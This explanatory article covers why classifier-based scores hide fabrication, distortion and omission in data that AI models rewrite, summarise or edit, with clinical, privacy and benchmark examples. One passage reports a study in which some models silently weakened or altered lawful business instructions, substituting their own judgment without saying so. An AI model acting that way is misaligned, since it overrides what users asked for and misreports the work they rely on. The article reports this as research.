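# When task-level metrics hide semantic corruption in model-transformed data

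## Data rewritten by models and how its usefulness is scored

Model-transformed data are records that an AI model has produced from other records and that people or other systems then use in place of the originals. For example, a language model may rewrite a customer's review so that nobody can recognise the customer, or turn a recorded consultation into a note for the patient's file. Any such process is a transformation, the original record is the source, and the resulting record is the output. Researchers often judge whether outputs are useful by checking whether a classifier, a program that sorts records into categories, still sorts them correctly.

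In *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025) ran a Yelp review of an optician through PrivFill, a program they built to disguise who wrote a text. In the original review, the customer thanks a shop called Eyesite and someone named Gene for new glasses, which come from Belgium, look unusual, and are light and comfortable. The customer also visits upmarket shops but buys frames and lenses at Eyesite. In the rewrite, the customer has bought "a custom set of frames" that are "made with top quality synthetic materials". The rewrite omits Belgium, Gene, the shop's name and the glasses' light weight, and it adds the custom frames and synthetic materials, which the original doesn't mention.

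Each review in this dataset is labeled positive or negative. Both versions are obviously positive, so a competent sentiment classifier will give them the same label, and a test that checks only the label will record a success. Some of the loss is deliberate, since a privacy tool ought to remove Gene. But the synthetic materials serve no such purpose and are a case of semantic corruption, a change in what a record says that its purpose does not permit. PrivFill blanks out a document's sentences one at a time, has a language model fill each gap using the surrounding sentences, and then joins the new sentences together. The model isn't given the sentence it is replacing, so it can pick up the mood of a gushing review from the rest of the text but has to make up details such as the synthetic materials.

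If a classifier performs as well on transformed records as it did on the originals, how much can a user conclude about the content the label does not cover? What else does the user need to know before relying on the records?

### The kinds of transformation in use

Rewriting for privacy lets the holder of sensitive text share a close version of it with researchers, who use that version to build or test software. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, work on student forum posts, which ethics boards often forbid universities to release even when the posts contain no identifying details. Their rewrites are for developers of educational software such as virtual teaching assistants. Many privacy rewriters add random noise to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal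 about any one person's data. The basic version of PrivFill adds no noise and offers no such guarantee.

In hospitals, transcription is often the first step of a longer chain. In the "ambient scribe" that Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a microphone records the consultation, speech recognition transcribes it, a language model drafts a structured note, and the clinician reviews and signs it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey in which 73% of US hospitals reported using such tools. The clinician relies on the note, as does everyone who later opens the patient's file. But the note can be badly wrong. For example, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found physical examinations written up in notes of telephone calls.

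Models summarise long records for people who will not read them in full. About a third of the hospitals surveyed by Richwine and colleagues use AI to write discharge summaries for patients, and about a third use it to summarise patients' charts for nursing handovers. Scribes can also produce referrals and letters to patients, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of their use in England. The reader of a referral was not at the consultation and usually has no recording to check it against.

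Companies that train language models also have models rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers, and then train other models on the result. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, call such rewrites a standard ingredient of training corpora, and say they are in demand because computing power has grown much faster than the supply of good natural text. The practice goes back at least to WRAP, a 2024 method that, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), improved the training of a fairly small model by rephrasing web text in several styles. Developers who train a model on rewrites rely on them, and the model's users do too without knowing it.

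In delegated editing, a user gives a model a working document and an instruction, then continues with the edited version. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give the example of splitting an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. They note that users, who may be accountants, programmers or other professionals, can lack the time or expertise to review the changes.

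The newest and most unusual of these transformations starts from a model's internal states rather than from text, and describes them in words. As a language model processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to put those numbers into words and another to recover the numbers from the words. They score a description by how close the recovered numbers are to the original ones. Auditors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, read these descriptions when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

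### Two ways of scoring the result

Most scores of transformed text come from one of two procedures. The first runs the same classifier on both versions of each record. The classifier may be a purpose-built program or a judge, which is a language model instructed to choose a label.

1. Transform every source record.
2. Run the classifier on each source and note the label.
3. Run the same classifier on each output and note the label.
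4. Count the records whose two labels match, and divide by the number of records.

The result is label agreement, which is 94% if 940 of 1,000 reviews keep their label after rewriting. Some researchers skip step 2 and compare the output's label with the known correct one, which can change the count. Suppose a classifier mistakes a sarcastic review for praise and makes the same mistake with the rewrite. The record counts as a match when compared with the classifier's label for the source, but as an error when compared with the correct label.

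Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, used a procedure much like this one. They replaced names, places and other identifying details in test questions with numbered placeholders and had the same five language models answer the original and the altered questions. They then put the real names back into the answers and scored both sets against reference answers. They used the gap between the two scores to measure the performance lost to anonymisation.

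A fixed classifier can also test whether a rewrite has removed information. Meisenbacher and colleagues train one on original Yelp reviews to recognise which of ten people wrote a review, then run it on the rewrites, where a lower score is better. A privacy rewriter therefore has to preserve the sentiment while hiding the author, and a separate classifier scores each. Neither classification task requires identifying where the frames came from.

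The other common procedure trains a new classifier on the outputs.

1. Divide the source records into a training set and a test set.
2. Transform the training records, and let each output keep the label of its source.
3. Train one classifier on the original training records and another, with the same settings, on the transformed ones.
4. Test both on the same original test records and compare their scores.

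Li and colleagues follow these steps with 1,000 student posts for training and another 1,000 for testing, and repeat the experiment with five random seeds. Depending on the dataset, their classifier predicts the subject of a post, how confused the writer was, or how demanding the thinking in the post was on a six-level scale. In research on synthetic tables, where a model usually generates new rows instead of rewriting old ones, the procedure is called "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real". In *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation*, Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2025) call it the most common protocol for judging how useful such data is.

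Meisenbacher and colleagues rewrote whole datasets, including the test records, and then repeated the training they had done on the originals. Testing on rewritten records can hide changes in meaning. If a rewriter turned every article about rugby into one about cricket, a classifier could learn that cricket means "sport" and lose no accuracy when the test articles had been changed in the same way. Roberts and colleagues apply the training procedure on a much larger scale. They train language models on mixtures of natural and rewritten text and measure how well the models predict unseen text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

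Task metrics use a downstream task to score transformed data. Label agreement and the accuracy of a model trained on that data are both task metrics.

### Why these scores are popular

Once the labels exist, a computer can calculate task metrics without anyone having to read a source and its output side by side. Labeling need not take much human effort either. For one of their datasets, Li and colleagues had a language model assign the labels, and experts agreed with 88 of a sample of 100.

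Checking the content directly takes far more work. To find the errors three commercial scribes had made in 565 notes, Fox and colleagues ran twelve separate searches over every note and collected 13,678 candidate errors. They then had two models argue against the 5,898 that looked important, and two clinicians examined samples of the result. The count still depended heavily on how strict the reviewing models were. In a subset of candidates, 9.3% survived under one instruction and 79.0% under another. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 professional fields. Their program for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. The score falls sharply if 200 grams of butter becomes 800, but does not change if it becomes 0.2 kilograms.

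People can compare texts by eye, but researchers do not always ask them about content. Li and colleagues paid college and graduate students to read original posts next to pairs of rewrites and judge which rewrite sounded more like the original writer. They told the raters to focus on wording and style.

There is another argument for task metrics besides cost. Stoian and colleagues observe that people often generate synthetic data to train models for real applications. If the data will only be used to train a particular classifier, that classifier's accuracy is close to what its developer cares about. A clinical note, however, has no such single use.

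### What the standard measures calculate

Accuracy is the share of records that a classifier labels correctly. It means little without a baseline, usually majority-class guessing, which gives every record the most common label. Of the 1,730 Yelp reviews that Meisenbacher and colleagues set aside for testing, 1,618 are positive, so a classifier that labels every review positive is 93.5% accurate.

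F1 combines precision and recall for one label at a time. For the positive label, precision is the share of reviews marked positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive reviews that the classifier finds. F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. The program that always answers "positive" has a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 100% for the positive label, so its F1 for that label is 96.7%. It never finds a negative review, so its F1 for the negative label is zero. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels, here 48.3%. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions before calculating, and when every record has exactly one label it equals accuracy, here 93.5%. The same useless program can thus score 48, 94 or 97, so it helps to check which F1 a paper reports.

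The other standard measures work on the text itself and need no labels. Suppose a source reads "The frames are from Belgium" and the output reads "The frames are from Italy".

Word error rate is the usual measure for transcripts. It counts the word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the output into the correct transcript, and divides by the number of words in the correct transcript. One substitution when the correct transcript has five words gives a rate of 20%. Every word counts equally, so getting "Belgium" wrong raises the rate as much as getting "the" wrong.

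ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, measures shared wording. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts have in common. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers often report either one as an F1 score. The two sentences about frames share four of their five words, in the same order, so they score 0.8 on both.

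Embedding similarity is meant to compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and around 0 if the texts are unrelated. Unlike ROUGE, this measure doesn't penalize paraphrase, but it is also likely to give a high score to a text that names the wrong country. Laban and colleagues judged generic embeddings too coarse to detect small changes in meaning, so they wrote their own comparison programs.

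Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns each word a probability given the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Meisenbacher and colleagues use it to check that rewrites read naturally. The calculation doesn't use the source text, so a fluent rewrite about synthetic materials can score as well as one about Belgium, whichever the source was about. They report perplexity, ROUGE and embedding similarity to help interpret results, not as explicit measures of usefulness.

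Researchers use "fidelity" in two senses. Stoian and colleagues use it for statistical resemblance. A synthetic table has this if its columns, and the relations between them, follow the same distributions as the real ones. When an output stands in for one particular source, fidelity has to mean the degree to which the output's claims match the source's, checked claim by claim. This is a stricter standard. For example, a thousand rewritten reviews could mention Belgium as often as the originals did but attach it to the wrong glasses.

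## Semantic corruption: fabrication, distortion and omission

Checking an output claim by claim requires a rule for which differences from the source count as errors. Suppose a patient's file contains the sentence "Anna Peeters moved to Ghent in 2019 and takes 5 mg of warfarin every evening". Warfarin prevents blood clots but makes bleeding more likely. A model rewriting this sentence can corrupt it by fabrication, distortion or omission.

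A fabrication is a claim in the output that the source does not support, such as "She is allergic to penicillin." A distortion is a source claim whose meaning changes in the output, such as "She takes 50 mg of warfarin every evening." An omission is a source claim that a user needs but the output leaves out. If the whole output is "Anna Peeters moved to Ghent in 2019", a doctor about to prescribe aspirin will not learn that she takes warfarin, and taking the two together increases the risk of bleeding.

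### Paraphrase, noise and permitted loss

A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the claims. "Anna Peeters takes warfarin every evening, in a dose of 5 mg" paraphrases the second half of the sentence. "Anna Peeters takes a 5 mg warfarin tablet every evening" is almost a paraphrase, but the source does not mention tablets.

People disagree about whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) told a language model to rewrite claims from scientific papers without changing their meaning. One claim, that 13% of a study's participants were smokers, became "roughly 13% identified as smokers" in the version written for a cautious tone. This turns an exact figure into an estimate and a fact about the participants into something they reported. In a check covering 282 claims, four researchers judged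 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals, but they often disagreed about which ones were not. Their agreement was only 0.25 on kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kappa comes out low when nearly all the answers are the same, and a statistic less sensitive to this gave 0.71.

Wu and colleagues also asked eleven models whether a table or figure supported each claim. Each model was, on average, more likely to accept the cautious versions, even when the evidence refuted the claim. This would be expected if the hedges had changed the meaning, because "roughly 13%" is easier to satisfy than "13%". Anyone counting distortions should decide beforehand whether to include added hedges.

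Random noise is a cause of changes, not a separate kind of change. A typing error that turns "Ghent" into "Ghemt" leaves the claim readable, but one that turns 5 mg into 50 mg is a distortion, even if it is accidental. Some noise is deliberate. A statistics office may add a random amount to every income in a table and publish the size of the noise so that users can still estimate averages. Each altered income is false, but that is acceptable for the table's purpose as long as nobody uses it to look up one person's income.

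Some losses are also acceptable, depending on the purpose. Every summary leaves things out, so omission is defined in terms of what a user needs. For example, a referral letter can leave out the patient's remarks about the weather.

### Four hard cases

In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) had language models rewrite more than 10,000 customer service conversations, replacing names, addresses and all numbers, including dates, with realistic fakes. Replacing "John Doe" with "David Smith" changes a claim in the source, but it is not corruption, because the purpose is to hide John Doe's identity. That purpose does not justify every change that results from the instruction, though. Suppose a customer complains on 9 May that a parcel promised for 2 May has not arrived. If the model picks the two new dates independently, the parcel may no longer be late. Hiding the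 customer's identity might require changing the dates, but not their order.

The reader also has to know that the names are fake. Albanese and colleagues tested whether a model could still answer questions about 50 of the conversations, using a table of substitutions to restore the real names where needed. For the better of two rewriting models, answers based on the rewrites matched answers based on the originals 95% of the time. That score overstates how useful the rewrites are to someone who doesn't have the table and takes the invented David Smith for a real customer.

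Replacing "Ghent" with "a European city" makes the output vaguer, but the source still supports it, so there is no fabrication or distortion. It is an omission only if the user needs to know the city, as an epidemiologist tracing an outbreak would but a developer building a program to sort medical letters by subject would not.

A model may also add a detail that is true but absent from the source. Suppose it adds "blood pressure normal" to the note of a visit at which nobody measured the patient's blood pressure. Even if the pressure was normal, the addition is a fabrication, because anyone who reads the note will assume someone measured it and may decide not to measure it again. However, a translator writing for foreign readers might be allowed to add "in Belgium" after "Ghent".

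In the last case, the model corrects a slip. A doctor dictates "500 grams of paracetamol", and the model writes "500 milligrams", which is obviously what the doctor meant. This improves a medication list but distorts the record for a researcher studying dictation errors, or a court that wants to know what the doctor said. A model can serve both uses by making the correction and flagging it.

Some recent models often make changes without flagging them. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as to draft payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. The study counted how often the models silently weakened or altered the request. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8% of the instructions and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, Claude acknowledged in about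 three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. These models were drafting new documents, so the figures are not corruption rates for transformed records, but users can't count on a model to correct only slips.

These cases show that the definition needs both the source, to reveal what changed, and the purpose, to determine which changes are errors. Whether the output matches the world matters only when the purpose requires it, as it does for a medication list. Because the definition depends on purpose, a developer who finds something missing from the outputs can declare afterwards that nobody needed it. Writing down the permitted changes before running the transformation prevents this. The same output can also be fine for one purpose and corrupt for another, so a dataset needs another check when someone finds a new use for it.

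### Checking each claim against the source

The most direct way to count corruption is to break the texts into atomic claims, which are statements short enough to be true or false on their own.

1. Split the output into atomic claims.
2. Look for each of them in the source. A claim with no counterpart there is a fabrication, and a claim whose counterpart has a different meaning is a distortion.
3. List the claims of the source that the user needs, and look for each of them in the output. The missing ones are omissions.

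Suppose a model rewrites the sentence about Anna Peeters as "Anna Peeters, who is allergic to penicillin, takes 50 mg of warfarin every evening". The rewrite contains four atomic claims: the allergy, the drug, the dose and the time of day. The source supports two of them, so the output is 50% supported. A pharmacist needs the drug, the dose and the time, and two of those three are correct.

The score depends on how finely the checker splits the text. If "takes 50 mg of warfarin every evening" counts as a single claim, the source supports none of the output's claims, and the score falls from 50% to zero. Splitting can also hide an invented connection. The source supports both claims in "She takes warfarin because she moved to Ghent", but a checker who looks only at those two claims will miss the "because".

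Reading every claim is slow, so researchers have tried using models to do it. Fox and colleagues found that the strictness of their reviewing models' instructions matters a great deal. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a "jury" of several language models can reliably replicate experts' fact-checking of clinical summaries. Its score measures whether required facts are present in the summary. This can reveal omissions, but a summary that contains every required fact may also contain an invented diagnosis.

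A shortcut is to ask a model to give the whole document one rating. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate from 0 to 100 how well edited documents preserved the meaning of the originals, then compared these ratings with the scores from their own comparison programs. The rank correlation was 0.63 overall, but only 0.47 for documents that were still about as long as the original, where missing text does not reveal the damage. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right, and embedding similarity matched the programs' scores less closely than GPT 5.4's ratings did. At about $4 per 1,000 ratings, using GPT 5.4 would also have roughly doubled the cost of the experiment.

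### Expert annotation

For clinical notes, the alternative is to pay doctors to read them. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did this with 450 notes from 18 experiments, most of which tested different instructions or workflows for GPT-4. The notes were mainly based on transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked it as hallucinated if the transcript did not support it. They also marked each transcript sentence as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

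Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated, and 84 of those (44%) were major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major. The two rates have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. A hallucination was much more likely to be major than an omission, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor using the notes would encounter major omissions more often.

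The percentages are also low partly because they are calculated per sentence. An average note had 29 sentences, so 191 hallucinated sentences come to about 0.4 per note. If no note had more than one, 42% of notes would contain a hallucination. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Such rates mean little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted.

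"Hallucination" in this study covers both fabrication and distortion. The doctors classed 82 of the 191 hallucinations as fabricated. Another 56 negated a clinically relevant fact, which makes them distortions. In 20, the model supplied a cause that nobody had mentioned, and in the remaining 33 it mixed up unrelated topics. The negations appeared mostly in the note's treatment plan section, where a colleague might act on them.

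The averages also hide large differences between experiments with the same model. In one set of 25 notes, the doctors found one major hallucination and ten major omissions. In another, they found 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. GPT-4 produced the worse set by first extracting a list of atomic facts from the transcript and then writing the note, so splitting a text into claims as part of the writing process does not guarantee accuracy. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves, with slightly more hallucinations than the model and fewer omissions.

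The doctors received £5 per note, so two readers for each of 450 notes would cost £4,500, before counting the senior clinicians' time. This is affordable for a study but not for every note a hospital produces. The study also covers only one model, in a 2023 version, and all its authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first instructions tested. The doctors compared the notes with transcripts, so if a speech recogniser had turned "fifteen" into "fifty" before GPT-4 saw the text, a note that repeated "fifty" would have passed.

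### Counting the words that matter

Word error rate gives that mistake no more weight than any other. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues, 2026) adapts measures that cover only named entities, such as people, places, organisations and dates. Its named entity error rate is (S + D) / N, where N is the number of entity words in the correct transcript, S is the number of those words that the recogniser replaced with another word, and D is the number it dropped.

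Suppose a speaker says "Anna Peeters moved to Ghent in 2019 for a job", and the transcript reads "Anna Peters moved to Kent in 2019 for a job". Two of the ten words are wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. Both errors are among the four entity words (Anna, Peeters, Ghent and 2019), so the entity error rate is 50%.

Rajasekhar and colleagues also measure the share of entities that do not appear anywhere in the transcript. Here "Anna Peeters" and "Ghent" are missing and "2019" is present, so the share is two thirds. Because "Peters" is recognisably the same name as "Peeters", they also tried accepting near matches, using a similarity score from 0 to 100 based on the letters two strings have in common. "Anna Peters" scores 96 against "Anna Peeters", and "Kent" scores 67 against "Ghent". A threshold of 90 accepts only the first pair, while a threshold of 60 also accepts the second, even though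 Kent and Ghent are different places. They know of no established threshold and tried values from 10 to 100.

The researchers blur recordings to protect privacy by stopping eavesdroppers from transcribing them, so they want errors. But the results are just as relevant to someone who needs an accurate transcript. With mildly blurred speech, a recogniser trained on blurred recordings from another source picked up 59% of the ordinary words in the test set at least once, but only 38% of the entities. After further training on recordings from the same domain as the test, these figures rose to 68% and 63%. The gain was largest for entities absent from the earlier training data, whose hit rate rose from 13% to 46%. Recognition of names thus depended heavily on whether they had appeared in the training data, which is worrying for any organisation whose recordings contain many local names.

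An average word error rate hides this because entities are rare. The test recordings last about ten seconds on average and contain about one entity each. The entity error rate does not count inserted words, so it misses names that the recogniser made up. It also misses a dropped "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Someone must also mark the entities in the correct transcripts before it can be calculated.

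### Round trips

Reversible edits make it possible to test a model without annotators or a reference answer. If a model splits an accounting ledger into several files and then merges them back in date order, the result should match the original ledger, and anything missing or different is damage. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, uses such round trips in 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the task doesn't require.

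Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through ten consecutive round trips (20 edits), each in a session with no memory of the previous ones. After each round trip, the comparison program for that domain scored the restored document against the original, with 100 for a perfect match. The table gives results for six models. A "severe failure" is a loss of at least ten points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure |
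|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three strongest models lost an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost about 50% on average. Short tests did not reliably predict results on long ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Python code was the only domain in which most models kept at least 98% of the document. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of the 52 domains.

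Severe failures accounted for at least 80% of the damage for every model. Between these failures, the documents often came through almost intact, and most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no severe failure. Someone who inspects a few edits may therefore see nothing wrong, which matters for deciding how many records to audit.

The kind of damage also changes as models improve. Missing items made up 70–73% of the loss in the weakest models but 22–27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, where the rest was content that was present but wrong. Wrong content is harder to notice because the document stays about the same length. The split is approximate because it comes from counting items before and after, and the count does not change if a model drops one ledger entry and invents another.

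Round trips have other limitations. A low score does not show which edit caused the damage. A high score may mean that the model only partly completed the first edit, which made it easier to undo. A judge model found partial attempts in about one in six of the edits it examined, so the published scores may be somewhat too high. The comparison programs cost nothing to run, but they can't detect changes to anything they do not extract. Most seriously, round trips only work for reversible edits. Summaries and privacy rewrites discard information on purpose, so no second edit can restore the source.

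The 25% figure applies to 20 edits with nobody checking in between. Microsoft's researchers call the benchmark a stress test in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* and point out that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. Basic tools did not help in the original experiment, where four GPT models that could run code and edit files lost another six points on average. Microsoft cautions that this simple setup does not represent systems built for a particular job.

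The models in the study date from March 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. Scores rose quickly, from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, which came out 16 months later. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tests somewhat newer models on a narrower task, deleting specified code and leaving everything else alone. The best of its twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79% of 200 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 74%. Most models failed mainly by leaving some of the unwanted code in place. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed, it had usually removed the right code but also deleted or changed something else.

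## What agreement on a label does and does not establish

Claim-by-claim checks and round trips compare the content of two texts, while label agreement compares a single property of each. Let x be a source record, T the transformation and f the classifier, so that T(x) is the output and f(x) is the source's label. Label agreement is then

A = P( f(T(x)) = f(x) ),

the probability that a record drawn at random from the dataset keeps its label.

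The classifier divides all possible texts into sets, one for each label. Matching labels show only that the source and the output are in the same set. The set of positive reviews includes praise for opticians, pizzerias and plumbers, so the labels still match if a model rewrites praise for an optician as praise for a pizzeria.

High agreement limits how much accuracy can change. If 98% of records keep their label, the classifier's accuracy on the outputs can differ from its accuracy on the sources by at most two percentage points, because an answer can only become right or wrong if the label changes. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high agreement, though. A yes/no classifier that is 90% accurate on both sources and outputs may get a different 10% of records wrong each time, in which case 20% of the labels have changed.

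Low agreement is a reason to read the outputs, but it does not prove corruption. A harmless paraphrase may change a classifier's label, and a judge model may label the same text differently on two runs.

### A writer who sees only the label

Suppose a writer has to rewrite 1,000 hotel reviews but sees only the label a classifier gave each one, "positive" or "negative". The writer hands in "We loved our stay and will be back" for every positive label and "The room was dirty and we left early" for every negative one. The classifier labels the first sentence positive and the second negative, so label agreement is 100%. But the outputs preserve nothing beyond the label of what the reviews said about the hotels or what happened there.

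Information theory measures this loss in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The writer's text depends on the source only through the slip, so it carries at most as much information about the source as the label does. The label carries one bit if half the reviews are positive, and less if the split is uneven. In the Yelp test set described earlier, where 93.5% of reviews are positive, it carries only about 0.35 bits. If the slip listed k yes/no labels, the text could carry at most k bits. Picking out one date of birth from a century of possible dates takes about 15 bits.

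These limits follow from the data processing inequality, the result that processing a signal can never add information about whatever produced it. QuantEcon's decision theory lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the inequality in detail.

Even if the writer invented a different story for each slip, with room numbers, names and breakfasts, the outputs would still carry at most one bit about each source, because the invented details do not depend on the source. Someone who read the outputs without the sources might well find nothing wrong with them.

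Even 100% label agreement can't distinguish a careful rewrite from text written by someone who never read the source. Most real transformations start from the whole source and keep much more than its label. PrivFill comes closer than most to writing without the source, since its model never sees the sentence it is replacing.

### One claim in six

In a less extreme case, the model keeps some of the content. Suppose it transforms 1,000 clinic notes with six claims each. One claim states whether the patient needs a follow-up appointment, and it alone determines the label. The others give the drug, the dose, an allergy, the main symptom and the date it began. The model preserves the follow-up claim in 98% of the notes but replaces each of the other claims with a plausible invention half the time.

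Label agreement is about 98%, though it could be slightly higher or lower because a changed follow-up claim may not change the label and the classifier may make mistakes. Of the 6,000 claims, 3,480 (58%) are right, made up of 980 follow-up claims and 2,500 others. If the errors are independent, only about 31 of the 1,000 notes are right throughout (0.98 × 0.5⁵ = 3.1%).

More generally, if the deciding claim survives with probability a and each of the other m − 1 claims with probability s, the share of correct claims is (a + (m − 1)s) / m. Label agreement estimates a but does not depend on s. The table keeps a at 98% and varies s.

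| Survival of each other claim (s) | Label agreement | Correct claims | Notes without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 98% | 99.7% | 980 |
| 90% | about 98% | 91.3% | 579 |
| 50% | about 98% | 58.0% | 31 |
| 0% | about 98% | 16.3% | 0 |

A model that keeps the claim that decides a label 98% of the time may keep other claims less often. The rates would probably be similar if errors fell at random, but the deciding claim is often the gist of the record. Other sentences repeat or imply it, so a model can recover it from context. The rest of a note, by contrast, may give no indication of the dose. In the optician review, the model kept the mood for this reason but not the mention of Belgium.

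A small random sample of the other claims would be much better evidence. If half of those claims are wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all correct is about one in a thousand.

### Uneven labels and chance correction

As with the Yelp reviews, a constant guess scores well when one label dominates. If only 50 of the 1,000 notes call for a follow-up, a model that turns every note into "No follow-up needed" reaches 95% agreement.

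When one label is rare, high overall agreement can also hide failures on it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need a follow-up, and the rewritten text drops it for 10 of them and adds one for 10 of the other 950. Agreement is 98%, but a fifth of the patients who need a follow-up may not get one.

The usual correction for chance agreement is kappa, which Wu and colleagues used for their annotators. The formula is κ = (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs among the sources and among the outputs. For the model that always writes "No follow-up needed", C is 0.95 and κ is zero. When 10 patients lose their follow-up and 10 gain one, C is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and κ is 0.79. With evenly balanced labels, the same 98% agreement would give a κ of 0.96.

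Kappa therefore exposes the constant guess and makes the lost appointments more visible. But the writer who sees only the label still gets a perfect κ of 1. The correction improves only the measurement of the label, so in the six-claim example κ is the same whether all the doses are right or none are.

### When the label is all anyone needs

For some uses, agreement is all that matters. Suppose a hospital uses the transformed notes only to classify which patients need a follow-up, count them, and phone them. If agreement is 100%, the count and the phone calls will be the same as with the original notes, even if the doses have changed. If agreement is 98%, the hospital will make a different decision about whether to phone for at most 2% of patients than it would with the originals.

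Any use that depends only on the label has the form g(f(x)), where g is whatever the user does with the label. If f(T(x)) = f(x), then g(f(T(x))) = g(f(x)). Texts by the writer who saw only the label would therefore serve this hospital just as well. If the hospital has declared that it permits any change that preserves the label, those texts would not count as corrupt.

Perfect label agreement does not guarantee that the outputs are good training data, even for a classifier that predicts the same labels, because training depends on how the words relate to the label. A classifier trained on the writer's two stock sentences would learn to tell those sentences apart and might fail on any real review.

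The positive result also has a statistical version, for users who treat a record as evidence about something else, such as whether a patient is ill. A summary of data is sufficient for a question if the rest of the data adds nothing to the answer once the summary is known. For example, the number of heads in 100 independent tosses is sufficient for judging whether a coin is biased, because the order of the tosses adds no further evidence. If a label is sufficient for a user's question, the user can answer it just as well without the rest of the record.

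David Blackwell used this idea to compare sources of evidence. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he calls each source an experiment and describes it by the probability of each observation in each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if a user can do at least as well with it in every decision problem. It is sufficient for the other if someone who has its result can simulate the other's result by adding randomness, without knowing the true state. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the converse holds when there are only two possible states. Sherman and Stein later proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

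The imitation is called a garbling. QuantEcon gives a numerical example, which can be read as a medical test with three results. Ill patients get a high, middle or low result with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and healthy patients with 10%, 30% and 60%. A clerk reports only "high" or "low", tossing a coin to choose between them for a middle result. Ill patients are then reported as "high" 75% of the time, and healthy patients 25% of the time.

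If half the patients are ill, a doctor who guesses the likelier state is right 75% of the time with either the original result or the clerk's report, so the clerk has done no damage by that measure. But a high result on the original test means a 6/7 (about 86%) probability of illness, while the clerk's "high" means only 75%. A doctor who operates only when that probability is above 80% can sometimes act on the original result but never on the clerk's report, and no one can recover the original result from the report.

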